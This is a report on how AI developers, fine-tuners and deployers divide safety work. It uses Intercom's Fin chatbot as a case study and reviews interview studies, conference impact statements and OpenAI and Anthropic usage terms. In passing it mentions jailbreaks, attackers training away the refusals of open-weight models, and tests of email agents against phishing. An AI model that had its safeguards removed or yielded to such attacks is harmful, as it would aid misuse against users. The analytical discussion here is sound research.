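# How AI developers assign responsibility for downstream safety work to others

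## Who does what between a model and its users

AI models usually pass through several organisations before reaching the people who use them. The developer trains a model and first releases it or sells access to it. Other organisations may train it further, run it on their servers or build it into a product, and each can make harm more or less likely. Developers often hold that much of the work of preventing harm belongs downstream, nearer to the model's final use. They may assign it to the deployer, the organisation that puts the model into a product or service, or to whoever alters the model after release. Some point to legislators or future researchers instead. Engineers take this view in interviews, and companies write it into contracts and model documentation. This division of labour is often sensible, because a deployer such as a hospital has knowledge of its patients that a model developer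 lacks. In other cases, the work falls to someone who cannot do it, or nobody is given it at all.

### One chatbot, end to end

Fin is a chatbot that answers customer-service questions for other companies. Its maker was called Intercom for years before renaming itself Fin. Salesforce (2026) announced in September that it had completed its purchase of the company, which had more than 30,000 client companies. To avoid confusion, this report calls the company Intercom and the chatbot Fin.

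Suppose a shopper types a question into the chat window on a retailer's website. The retailer is the deployer. The chat runs on nine models, which Fin describes on its product page. Some detect the language, summarise the problem, search the retailer's help articles and rank the results. A larger model, Apex, then writes an answer or passes the question to a human.

Apex began as an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Intercom then fine-tuned it, training it further to change what it does. In *AI model training and fine-tuning*, a help page for clients, Doyle (2025) says that the training text came from past Fin conversations, stripped of names and other identifiers, and that the model runs on Intercom's Amazon Web Services infrastructure. In March 2026 Intercom declined to tell the news site VentureBeat who developed the original model, citing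 competition and its plans to switch base models over time. The company describes the base of the current version, Apex 2.0, only as "a stronger base model".

*Intercom AI Products*, Sher's guide for clients' lawyers and security staff, explains that Intercom's products can also use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that are hosted on outside servers. The table combines these two help pages with Intercom's product terms in force in June 2026.

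| Party | In Fin's case | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Retailers and shoppers, through past chats | Their own chats | Whether new chats go into training (the retailer can opt out) |
| Developer of the open-weight model | A firm Intercom does not name | Its own training data and tests | Its next release, but not the copy Intercom runs |
| Developers selling access | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Requests as they pass through, without storing them | The model, and whether it answers |
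| Fine-tuner | Intercom | The model's parameters and Fin's chats | The choice of model, its further training, the hand-off to humans |
| Host | Amazon Web Services | The workload on its servers | Whether the servers run |
| Deployer | The retailer | Chats with its own customers, and Fin's settings | Help articles, instructions to Fin, the date it goes live |
| End user | The shopper | The answer, and a notice that it comes from AI | Only what they type |

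The word "deployer" could also fit Intercom, since it builds the models into a product, and legal definitions of the term differ. Such overlaps are common. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) collected over 13,000 public documents and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations. They call one organisation upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. By that definition, the retailer is both upstream and downstream of Intercom, because its customers' chats help to train the model it rents. Cen and colleagues therefore prefer to think of these relationships as a network, although "AI supply chain" remains the usual name.

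The retailer has the narrowest view of any company in the table. It cannot choose which models Fin uses, and its contract forbids it to try to discover the product's underlying components. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call the limit of what a company can see the "accountability horizon". A company can generally see whom it deals with directly, and perhaps one step further. The developer does not know the many settings in which others will use its model, and the deployer does not know how the developer trained and tested it. They argue that in many cases nobody knows enough about both the model and its uses to assess the risks reliably.

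Some products are more complicated than Fin. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said its customer-service agent runs on 13 models, including ones from OpenAI, Alibaba and Google (Fortune, 2025). If one of those models has a fault, Airbnb inherits it and may have trouble tracing it to its source.

### What a developer can still do after release

What a developer can do after releasing a model depends on where the model runs. With access through an application programming interface (API), customers send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back without receiving the model itself. With open weights, customers download a copy of the model.

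A developer's ability to monitor use depends on how it releases its model. OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by risk. Under its developer guidance, a customer organisation that repeatedly reaches a high level receives an error message and a warning email, and loses access if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. The developer of an open-weight model does not receive users' requests. Even over an API, monitoring can be partial. According to one passage in Sher's guide, outside providers check Intercom's prompts for harmful content, but according to another they review only data about the prompts, which leaves a client unsure how much anyone upstream is monitoring.

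Patching differs just as much between hosted and downloadable models. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a model on its own servers can fix it for every customer at once, though customers may not welcome a change in a model they have already tested. If the model has been released for download, the developer can publish a corrected version but has to rely on users to switch to it.

Developers also have more power to refuse or withdraw access when they serve a model through an API than when they release its weights. Cobbe and colleagues observed in 2023 that API providers reserve the right to change, withdraw or cancel services at will, but found few if any checks on who customers were or what they intended. Some vetting now exists for the riskiest uses. OpenAI, for example, has an access programme with entry criteria for life-science customers who want a less restricted service. An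 open-weight developer can forbid a use in its licence, but it cannot switch off a model running on someone else's computer. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it warned that determined attackers could train away the models' refusals, and that it would then be unable to add mitigations (measures that make a harm less likely or less severe) or revoke access. Businesses using the models would in some contexts have to reproduce the protections that OpenAI provides to its API customers.

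When a model's weights are open, whoever runs a copy has the power to monitor, patch and withdraw it, and to refuse clients. Intercom has these powers over Apex, just as OpenAI has them over its own models. Someone who runs Apex's base model on a private machine is the only person with these powers over that copy, and may also be the person misusing it.

Developers hand over much of the responsibility for safety through three kinds of document that accompany their models. A model card describes a model's abilities, limits and risks, and a system card does the same for a whole product. OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a model card because others would build those models into their own systems. An acceptable use policy lists the uses a supplier forbids. Intercom's *Terms & Policies*, for instance, forbids clients to use the company's AI products in healthcare where a wrong answer could damage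 someone's health. A licence sets the legal terms on which others may use, copy or alter a model.

### Having the task, having to explain, having to pay

"Responsible" can mean several things in these documents, and arguments go wrong when people switch between meanings. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024), a paper on safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars, uses a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. One of its categories, role responsibility, covers the tasks and duties that come with a position.

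Someone is accountable when they have an enforceable obligation to answer questions from a forum, such as a regulator or an oversight committee, which can judge the answers and may impose sanctions. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) adopt this account from the political scientist Mark Bovens in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or pay a penalty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, writers frequently equate responsibility with liability and overlook the other aspects of responsibility.

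A party can hold any one of these without the others. Intercom promises clients that it will remain liable if an outside model provider causes a breach of their data-protection agreement. If an engineer at that provider mishandled a retailer's data, Intercom would be liable for a task it did not perform. The position is nearly the opposite for the accuracy of Fin's answers. Intercom picks the base model and trains it, so it does a large part of the task, yet it gives clients no warranty for the output and no indemnity (a promise to cover their losses). These terms do not settle whether Intercom would be liable to a shopper, who never signed the contract. A party may also have to explain a system without doing the task or being liable for it. Cooper and colleagues note that a corporate officer or a government buyer may have to account for a system because of their position, without having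 built any of it.

Blame is also poorly matched to these duties. Ryan and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for a human operator who takes the blame for outputs they did not create and may not understand, simply because they were nearest when things went wrong.

### The problem of many hands

Suppose Fin tells a shopper that a kettle has a three-year guarantee when the guarantee lasts only one year. The retailer may have left an old help article online. The search model may have fetched the page for a different kettle, or Apex may have misread the right page, perhaps because of a tendency from its original training. Someone at Intercom also decided that the system's error rate was low enough for release, so everyone involved can truthfully say that others contributed to the mistake.

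The political theorist Dennis Thompson introduced the phrase "many hands" for this difficulty, and in 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing. Cooper and colleagues, Nissenbaum among them, restate and quote her argument. It starts from the ordinary idea that a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault in doing so. When many people contribute, the person who caused the harm may not be the one at fault. The most visible cause is often some distance from the "locus of decision making", so finding the component that failed may not identify anyone who made a decision.

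Nissenbaum traced the problem through four levels, all of which can operate at once. In companies that produce software, no single person is responsible for every decision. Scattered groups of engineers within them write separate modules and borrow others from outside. The finished system then depends on other systems, which may be unreliable themselves, and it runs on hardware whose failures can be hard to tell apart from faults in the code. Machine learning adds to the problem because a borrowed model is itself the work of many people.

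She worried that too often nobody would accept responsibility, either because they were truly puzzled about who was responsible or because they wanted to avoid blame. She listed "ownership without liability" as a separate barrier. Software firms claimed full property rights in their products, while their licences disclaimed responsibility for the consequences. Cobbe and colleagues think cloud services have made this problem worse, because a provider can now keep control of its product long after the sale and still disclaim responsibility for the results.

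Researchers disagree about how hard it is to trace a harm back through a borrowed model. Cooper and colleagues call it "an addressable technical challenge". Cobbe and colleagues are more pessimistic, because the people involved now belong to separate organisations that may not know of one another. Fin offers some support for both views. Intercom could presumably work out from its own records which of its nine models made the error about the kettle, but a retailer that wanted to trace the error into the base model would not know whom to ask.

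### Telling delegation from deflection

If safety work has to be divided among many people, each task must reach the person meant to do it. Safety engineers already look for failures in this process. Ryan and colleagues build on a method for finding tasks in an organisation that nobody is responsible for, that two people are responsible for without realising it, or that the responsible person hasn't been told about.

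This report applies a similar test to AI, which is its own and has no legal force. A handover of safety work is delegation if the task is specific, it goes to a named recipient with the information and means to do it, and someone checks that it gets done. If any of these is missing, the handover is deflection. A named recipient is a particular organisation that can know the task is its own, which excludes "the community" or "downstream users". The party handing over the work can provide the means. For example, Anthropic says it may give organisations that serve minors a child-safety system prompt, a block of standing instructions for the model. The test does not decide who should pay, and a company can fail it in good faith.

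OpenAI's "safety identifiers" are a good example of assigning safety work to a deployer. OpenAI can see which app a dangerous request came from, but not which of the app's users sent it. It therefore asks the deployer to attach a stable code for each user to their requests, scrambled so that it reveals no personal information. The task is specific, and it falls to the organisation that holds the account and knows its own users. OpenAI supplies the field to fill in and sample code. It then monitors the traffic and blocks an individual identifier if it is highly confident that the user has broken its policies. For its cybersecurity models, OpenAI warns that a deployer that sends no identifiers risks having its entire organisation suspended.

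The identifiers are "recommended but not required", and a block achieves little unless the deployer also stops the same person from opening a new account. OpenAI asks deployers to do this but may notice a failure only when the abuse resumes. It also cannot currently unblock an identifier, even if the user was blocked by mistake. Despite these weaknesses, the arrangement gives the work to the party best able to do it, and deployers who neglect it face a consequence.

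Intercom's terms say clients must not rely on any output, or encourage others to rely on it, without independently evaluating it, "including, without limitation, by using human review". This makes sense for Copilot, which assists human support agents, because an agent can read a suggestion before acting on it. It fails for Fin, which replies to the shopper directly. VentureBeat reported a response time of 3.7 seconds for the first version of Apex, and an average of 67% of customers' issues resolved with no human involved. A retailer that reviewed each answer first would lose the speed and automation it is paying for.

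More charitably, "evaluating" might mean testing Fin before launch and sampling its conversations afterwards. Sher's guide tells clients to validate and test their own content and instructions before going live. A retailer can do that much, since it knows its own returns policy, but the guide mentions no check by Intercom that clients have done it. Intercom pays for outside testing of Fin every quarter, but Doyle lists only privacy, data leakage and intellectual property as the areas tested, not the accuracy of Fin's answers.

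## What researchers and engineers say about whose job mitigation is

Engineers often say that preventing harm is someone else's job, even when no contract assigns it to anyone else. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI. They included university researchers, open-source contributors and employees of eight companies, ranging from small start-ups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI systems can do harm, but they almost always thought dealing with it was the job of someone outside their team.

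### Modularity and the next person in the chain

Widder and Nafus list the profit motive among the causes but emphasize modularity most, the practice of building software from self-contained parts. A programmer who uses such a part needs to know its inputs and outputs but not how it works inside. Software engineers have worked this way since the 1970s because it lets them split a large system among many people. A retailer benefits similarly when it adds Fin to its website without learning how nine models produce an answer.

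Widder and Nafus warn that engineers who have learned to ignore the inside of the next module may also ignore what the next person does with their work. The effect was strongest among people who made general-purpose tools. One academic had found a new way to optimise machine-learning models and described the possible applications as "potentially endless". When the interviewer asked which uses would worry him, he could think only of general ways people can abuse machine learning.

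Another interviewee compared his work to making pipe-making equipment for a buyer who uses the pipe for gun barrels. "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun," he said. The comparison has some force, since a toolmaker cannot inspect everything its customers produce, but it leaves out partial control. An engineer in the same study had found a way to exercise some. His team offered tools for face detection, which finds faces in an image, but removed the parts that would have made it easy to build facial recognition, which identifies whose they are. Anyone determined enough could still train a recognition model, but it would take more work.

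The clearest case of passing on responsibility came from an engineer who built machine translation demonstrations from existing open-source components and released them as open source. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework because other people had made it. He also did not think it was his job to deal with biased translations, since "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". He assumed that any engineer who used his work would know what bias was.

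Under the test in the previous section, this is deflection. The engineer had no particular client in mind, relied on clients' general knowledge instead of telling them which biases his system had, and had no way to check whether they did anything about those biases. But Widder and Nafus did not think he was making excuses. He had begun the interview by apologising that his project was too simple to be of much use to a study of ethics.

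His view would do less damage if people closer to the user reliably took on the task. Interviewees believed that they had more control as the range of possible uses narrowed. But the technical lead of a company that built virtual-reality software for defence clients, who was near the end of the chain, was also glad of some distance. He said that programme managers acted as a "buffer" between engineers and users, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". His company vetted its customers, which a developer of freely downloadable tools can hardly do, but he thought that he personally should stay out of conversations with them.

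The engineers' division of labour also has a technical problem, because it assumes cleaner boundaries than the technology has. Hopkins and Klyman (2025) argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains lack the modularity that would make failures easy to isolate and correct. For example, if a translation model has learned a bias from its training data, every product built on it may inherit that bias.

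Employers reinforce the habit by how they allocate work. One engineer said nobody above him had given him time to think about responsible AI. A user-experience researcher whose job was to talk to customers thought his knowledge of them might have been useful in the ethics assessments, but software engineers filled these in because the task was not part of his role. On another team, a contractor wrote the first model card. Engineers tended to regard this kind of work as paperwork they had to finish before a release.

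Growth makes it even harder for developers to know who is downstream. A designer working on an open-source machine-learning framework knew all its current clients and was confident that none did harm. He expected to lose that knowledge once the framework went public and had perhaps 10,000 clients. Others welcomed growth as a reason to leave ethics aside, and one worried that raising ethics with every customer would drive business away.

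Widder and Nafus cite earlier evidence of such attitudes. They say a 2020 study by Orr and Davis shows that engineers don't consider business relationships part of their work when those relationships are hard to fit into modules.

### Located accountability

Widder and Nafus prefer an idea from the scholar Lucy Suchman, "located accountability", in which people start from what they can see in their own position and from their relationships with their suppliers and the people who use their work. Many ethics checklists instead ask engineers to consider every way a system might do harm, as though each of them could see and control the whole chain. The translation engineer could not foresee every use of his demonstration, but he could have written down the biases he knew of and given clients a way to add those they found later.

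Widder and Nafus suggest three ways to put this into practice. The most cautious keeps the present division of labour but makes it explicit. A manager would decide who fills in which part of a model card, and each company that received the model would add what it knew. This is easy to adopt, but it gives no say to the people the system might harm.

A more ambitious version would strengthen the links between companies. Customers would routinely ask suppliers for model cards, or ask whether people had consented to the use of their data in training, and contracts would back up the answers. Buyers of physical goods already ask such questions. The most radical version gives up modularity and has developers build each system with the people it will affect. In one project that Widder and Nafus cite, producing a patient intake form this way took 19 months of weekly meetings with community health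 workers, then six months of less frequent ones.

They proposed these but did not test them. The third seems unlikely to work for a general-purpose model with millions of users, and they acknowledge that it raises awkward questions about tools far upstream. The second looks more practical. It would also meet much of the test for delegation, because each company would know whom it was dealing with and what it had to ask.

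### Leaving the last check to the user

A smaller, earlier study had found developers relying on the people furthest downstream. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies whose work ranged from healthcare software to vehicles. All six said that considering ethics was useful to their organisation, but that their development practices did not take it into account.

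The developers were concerned about harm. The vehicle developer, for instance, wanted a system that would do less harm than humans in the same situation. But Vakkuri and colleagues concluded that developers left the main responsibility to the user, regardless of how much responsibility they had shown themselves. The developers took what precautions they could and thought it was then up to users to stay safe. A doctor, for example, had to make an informed decision based on the system's data.

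The same developers thought users would gain little from technical details. One made software that gives suggestions to workers in paper plants. The workers did not know what happened inside it, he said, and "we don't feel that they really need to know". Vakkuri and colleagues point out that developers expected users to judge a system's output critically but saw little reason to show them how it worked.

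The tension may be less severe than it sounds. A plant worker can notice a bad suggestion without understanding a neural network, but has to know when the system is likely to be wrong. Three of the six developers said they educated their customers or users, which could provide that knowledge. A fourth worried about how to explain that the system's information was uncertain, but admitted to not having really spoken to the end users. Six interviews are too few to show how common any of this is.

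### What researchers wrote when a conference asked

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring every paper to include a statement of its possible good and bad effects on society. For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos read statements from the 1,899 papers in random order until they stopped finding new themes, which gave them a sample of 300.

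Nanayakkara and colleagues found that 72 of the 300 statements (24%) indicated, explicitly or implicitly, who was responsible for acting on a recommendation. Another 22 (7.3%) recommended some action without specifying whose job it was. At least 206 therefore did neither. The 24% includes researchers who took on a task themselves, such as joining policy discussions about a technology, so it is not the share who passed responsibility to others. Other statements named practitioners, companies, policymakers or the research community, but the paper does not give separate counts for these groups.

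NeurIPS stopped requiring impact statements the following year. Instead, it encouraged authors to discuss negative effects and gave them a checklist. Reviewers could also now have a paper rejected on ethical grounds alone. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, a 2022 study by Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, found statements in 768 of the 2021 papers, about a third of the total, and analysed a random sample of 231.

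Many of these authors attributed the danger to what other people might do. They warned of malicious users in 33 statements (14%), and of people applying a method in the wrong setting or otherwise misusing it in 41 (18%). In another 23, they attributed the problem to bad input, such as biased data or a flawed model on which the new one depended. They proposed a mitigation in only 26 statements (11%), and described one they had implemented in five (2.2%). One of the five concerned the environmental impact of training large models, and its authors had developed a method that needed much less computation.

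The 11% is a share of all the statements, including some whose authors saw no harm to mitigate, so the other 89% did not all identify a danger and then ignore it. But some of the proposals that Liu and colleagues counted had very little substance. One set of authors recognised that others could use their algorithm to identify minorities and discriminate against them. Their remedy was that "it should be ensured" that nobody could use the method harmfully, but they did not say who should ensure it or how. Widder and Nafus found that the engineers they interviewed also often used the passive voice to describe decisions they could have made differently.

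When authors did assign the work, Liu and colleagues found that they gave it to three kinds of recipient:

- **Practitioners.** One paper told practitioners to "pay sufficient attention to various perspectives on their problems" and to the paper's assumptions when they applied its method. The reasoning is that people who know a field are better placed to spot its risks, which is also the main argument for giving safety work to deployers. But Liu and colleagues found that such warnings set a large and undefined task, with little guidance on how to do it.
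- **The subfield.** The authors of a paper on clustering, which sorts data into groups, acknowledged that clustering methods in general can have problems with fairness and privacy. They did not expect their own work to add any new harm "beyond what is already known".
- **Future work.** A paper on meta-learning, in which models learn how to learn new tasks, called for "further study of uncertainty quantification" to minimise harm if anyone deployed the method. Some people defend reliance on later research as a general policy, but here nobody in particular had to do the study.

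Liu and colleagues illustrate each of these with quotations but do not count them, so it is unclear which was most common.

The subfield argument is the hardest of the three to dismiss. One clustering paper cannot solve the fairness problems of clustering, and it seems harsh to hold its authors responsible for them. But anyone who writes a clustering paper can say the same. This is Nissenbaum's problem of many hands across a whole field. Some of the conference's ethics reviewers accepted the argument. One defended a paper that used questionable datasets because the matter "should not be assigned to a single set of authors". Another was less forgiving of authors who had replied, in effect, that every other method needed as much data as theirs.

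The reviewers also asked for discussion of ethical problems more often than for mitigation. Liu and colleagues examined 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers. In 49 of the reviews, reviewers recommended that authors identify or discuss a problem more fully, and in 26 they recommended steps towards mitigating one. An author could therefore satisfy many reviewers by describing a problem more fully, without doing anything to mitigate it.

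### Could the authors have foreseen the harm?

A more sympathetic reading of these statements is that some researchers cannot tell how others will use their work. A theorem about how quickly an algorithm converges might be used in a medical scanner, in a missile, or not at all, so its author could only guess at a mitigation. Liu and colleagues accept that authors sometimes cannot foresee or mitigate the consequences of their work.

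NeurIPS has also told authors that such answers are acceptable. In 2020, its guidance let authors whose work was very theoretical write that the discussion did not apply to them. In later versions of the checklist, the conference says it expects many papers to be "foundational research and not tied to particular applications". It says authors should point out any direct path to a harmful use and "could also discuss" ways to mitigate it. This wording appears in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), and the checklist printed in November with *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) still had the passages on foundational research and mitigation. An author who proposes no mitigation may therefore be following the instructions.

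Leaving mitigation to others sometimes seems reasonable. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) offers a way to understand the effects of different training set-ups using less compute. It answers "N/A" to the question about social impact, explaining that the method is itself a tool for understanding neural networks. Such a tool is only distantly connected to any particular harm, and it is not obvious what mitigation the paper should have promised.

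The 2020 figures partly support this reading. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) examined the statements in all 1,898 papers that remained after the conference took one down. About 10% of authors effectively opted out of writing a statement. The rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for papers about applications, as we would expect if authors opted out mainly because they could not foresee any use for their work.

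Even so, three-quarters of the theory papers included some attempt at a statement, which their authors were allowed to skip. Nanayakkara and colleagues likewise found 30 statements whose authors called their work theoretical but still described possible or indirect effects, along with 27 whose authors said that theoretical work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences. Theorists can evidently say something about how people might use their results, but it is less certain that they can foresee the harms. Ashurst and colleagues counted any statement longer than 60 words as an attempt, whatever it said, and some of the 30 statements describe hoped-for benefits, such as helping to design better privacy tools.

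Being unable to foresee uses is a fair defence for some theoretical papers, but not for authors who described a misuse themselves. The authors who worried about discrimination against minorities knew what could go wrong. They might have been unable to prevent it, but they could have said what users of their algorithm should test for.

### What people say and what they do

None of this directly shows how researchers and engineers behave. Authors write impact statements for reviewers, usually when the research is nearly finished. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to the 2020 conference. The majority spent less than two hours on the statement. A short, vague paragraph may reflect time pressure more than a considered view of responsibility. Liu and colleagues worry that writing these statements could backfire, because researchers who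 keep writing that the effects of their work are beyond their control may come to believe it.

People can also reduce harm in ways that a model card or an impact statement would not record. Widder and Nafus interviewed an engineer whose team had been asked by a client to track the movements of garment workers. She watched the training videos, which showed people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the system would mark them as idle when they took a break. The team kept giving the project low priority until the client lost interest.

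The best evidence on whether researchers act on what they say comes from another conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations, which makes all its submissions and reviews public. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) looked for rejected or withdrawn papers that reviewers had flagged on ethical grounds. They matched 446 of these with a later public version and compared the two versions.

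| What changed after the ethics flag | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing visible that related to the concern | 217 |
| Mainly the wording, such as the discussion of harms | 153 |
| Research methods, procedures such as consent or data access, or both | 76 |

Only 17% of the papers showed a change in the research itself, such as removing identifying details from the data or adding safety evaluations. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 cases and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. The test for delegation includes a check because such promises tended to lapse when no one was checking.

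Nishi and colleagues could not count projects that researchers abandoned because of an ethics flag, so they may underestimate the effect of flagging. Some flags may have been mistaken, in which case researchers were right to leave the work unchanged. The flags also covered issues such as consent and privacy during the research, as well as downstream harm. The study shows a gap between discussing an ethical problem and changing the work, but it does not measure how often researchers hand mitigation to someone else.

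Attitudes in industry have probably shifted since the earliest interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the more recent studies, practitioners were more aware of responsible AI and more likely to work at companies with dedicated staff and established procedures for it. But researchers in more than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development.

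Most of this research also depends on what people tell interviewers. Deng and colleagues counted 106 studies that used interviews, but only two that ran controlled experiments and three that used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work.

The largest gap in the research concerns the companies that now build the most capable models. No one appears to have repeated Liu and colleagues' analysis on NeurIPS papers written since 2021. Deng and colleagues found that most studies of industry still dealt with older kinds of machine learning, and called for research inside laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. What engineers told Widder and Nafus in or before 2022 may not hold at these laboratories. Many of their interviewees worked several steps away from the public, whereas a company such as OpenAI trains its models and sells them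 directly to users.

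## The case for placing safety with deployers

The translation engineer who left final responsibility with his client could have given a better reason, which is that a deployer can know who is using the model. The same output can be useful or dangerous depending on who asked for it and what they do next, and the request is often the only information a model has. A nurse, a worried parent and someone considering suicide might all ask for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller in the same words. A hospital that offers the model only to logged-in clinical staff knows which of them is asking, and can set the model up accordingly.

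### Why a model cannot tell phishing from marketing

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a general argument on this point, mainly about misuse. Whether a use is harmful depends on its context, and anyone who wants to misuse a model can leave that context out of the request. The model then lacks the information it needs to decide correctly. A developer can train it to refuse the whole category of request, which turns away honest users, or to allow the category, which helps dishonest ones.

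Better training does not solve the problem of people leaving out the purpose of a request. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish this problem from jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its own rules, which developers might one day fix. Someone who omits the purpose has not tricked the model into breaking any rule.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask someone to open an attachment, but plenty of ordinary emails do that too. The malicious part is the attachment, or the web page behind a link, and the model that writes the email never receives either. A developer that wanted to be sure its model never wrote a phishing email would have to stop it from writing emails. Email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses can deal with the malicious part directly, and engineers have been improving them for a couple of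 decades, so they would make these tools the main defence.

They make the same argument about disinformation. A propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. This may work better than lying. They cite research that found true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask is about synthetic biology in general, so the only way to guarantee that a model doesn't help is for it to refuse all bioengineering requests.

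This doesn't by itself show that the deployer should be responsible, though. The recipient's email provider usually runs the email scanner and may have no connection with the model, and the deployer might be the criminal. Narayanan and Kapoor want defences at "attack surfaces", the places downstream where attackers use a model's output. The deployer is the right party to act when it controls one of those places, or when the person misusing the model is its customer.

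They acknowledge that downstream defences place a great burden on the rest of society, and think developers should morally bear some of it, since developers profit from the beneficial uses. They also want outsiders to lead red teaming, in which testers deliberately look for ways to make a model do harm. A developer has reason to avoid finding out that its model is useful for hacking. If it knew, and had no way to prevent this, it would have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway.

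### A robot in a care home and a robot in a factory

Safety engineers have long held a similar view about accidents. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot that could work in either a care home or a factory. In the care home it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can use. In the factory it would mainly endanger the workers who service it, so the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they come near. Engineers could not learn which safeguard the robot needed by testing it on its own.

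In fields such as aerospace, engineers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. Tests of a general-purpose model can supply only part of such a case, because they are not tied to a particular application or environment.

The car industry has a procedure for analysing a component before anyone knows how it will be used, but McDermid and colleagues report that it is difficult in practice. One of them advised on an electric motor that might drive a single wheel or a whole axle. The range of possible uses made the analysis more complex than it would have been for an actual design, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

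Context also affects how good a model needs to be. McDermid and colleagues note that jailbreaks can succeed in tens of percent of attempts in developers' tests, whereas safety engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million operations. Whether such a jailbreak rate is acceptable depends on what the model is connected to.

The deployer's own choices can also change the failure rate. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 models as email agents facing phishing, using 10 strategies for writing the system prompt. Across 220,000 evaluations, the results depended strongly on the combination of prompt and model. One model let through under 1% of phishing emails with one prompt and did much worse with another. Since the deployer usually writes this prompt, a developer that tested only the model would not know how well the finished agent resisted phishing.

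Operators in older industries have safety duties for much the same reason. Airlines run their own safety-management systems even though Boeing or Airbus built the aircraft. In 2011 US regulators told banks to manage the risks of the financial models they used, including models bought from vendors. A vendor could test its model thoroughly and still not know that a bank was applying it to the wrong kind of loan.

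But these comparisons also count against leaving safety entirely to deployers. According to McDermid and colleagues, this kind of analysis requires knowledge of the design, so the developers of aircraft and medical systems do much of it themselves, under independent scrutiny. A hospital that rents a language model lacks that knowledge. McDermid and colleagues would like upstream testing to identify general ways models fail, which downstream engineers could then look for in their own setting. For example, if a model is known to struggle with conditions unlike its training data, a team building a self-driving car could check whether French and German road signs differ enough to cause trouble. Deployers can do their share properly only after the developer has done some work and passed on the results.

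### What OpenAI and Anthropic require of their customers

Developers that sell API access write the case for deployer responsibility into their rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) contain deployers' main duties, and the current versions of both took effect in November 2026. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) contain further duties.

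| Document | What the customer takes on | What the developer keeps | What the developer checks or can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Usage Policy* | Having a qualified person review high-risk recommendations, and telling the people affected that AI was involved | Real-time blocks on some outputs, and decisions about who may have them adjusted | Use of its services, with warnings, limits or loss of access for violations |
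| Anthropic, *Commercial Terms* | Judging whether outputs suit its purpose, and warning its own users to check facts | Defending customers against intellectual-property claims | The customer's identity and use, by asking for information |
| OpenAI, *Usage policies* | Human review of high-stakes actions, and a licensed professional's involvement in advice that requires a licence | Moderation tools and guidance for developers | Use of its services, plus advance review of a few kinds of customer |
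| OpenAI, *Service terms* | Overseeing agents, and obeying the law on medical uses | Defending API customers against intellectual-property claims | Whether a customer seeking that defence had ignored or disabled safety features |

Anthropic's rule on human review comes closest to delegating safety work to deployers. Suppose a clinic uses Claude, Anthropic's model, to suggest changes to patients' medication. Someone trained to evaluate the suggestions, and licensed if the law requires it, must review each one before it reaches the patient and must have the authority to change it. The task is specific, and a clinic employs people who can do it.

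The rule's weak point is that Anthropic cannot tell by monitoring traffic whether a doctor considered Claude's suggestion or just clicked "approve", because the review takes place after the answer has left Anthropic's servers. Anthropic could find out more by asking, since its commercial terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about their use. The rule passes the delegation test only where Anthropic makes such requests.

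Anthropic has also changed which customers must do this. In 2025, its *Usage Policy Update* limited the high-risk requirements to outputs that consumers would see and excluded dealings between businesses. The current rule covers decisions about individuals even if they never see the output. A lender that uses Claude internally to set someone's credit limit now needs a qualified person to review the recommendation. This fits the context argument better, since an applicant can be refused a loan without seeing a chatbot.

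For equipment that could injure someone, Anthropic requires a person who can stop it at any time. It also requires the equipment, or a controller independent of the model, to enforce limits on things such as speed, force and dose. These limits closely resemble the care-home robot's force limit, which only the deployer could install and which an inspector could test without knowing anything about Claude.

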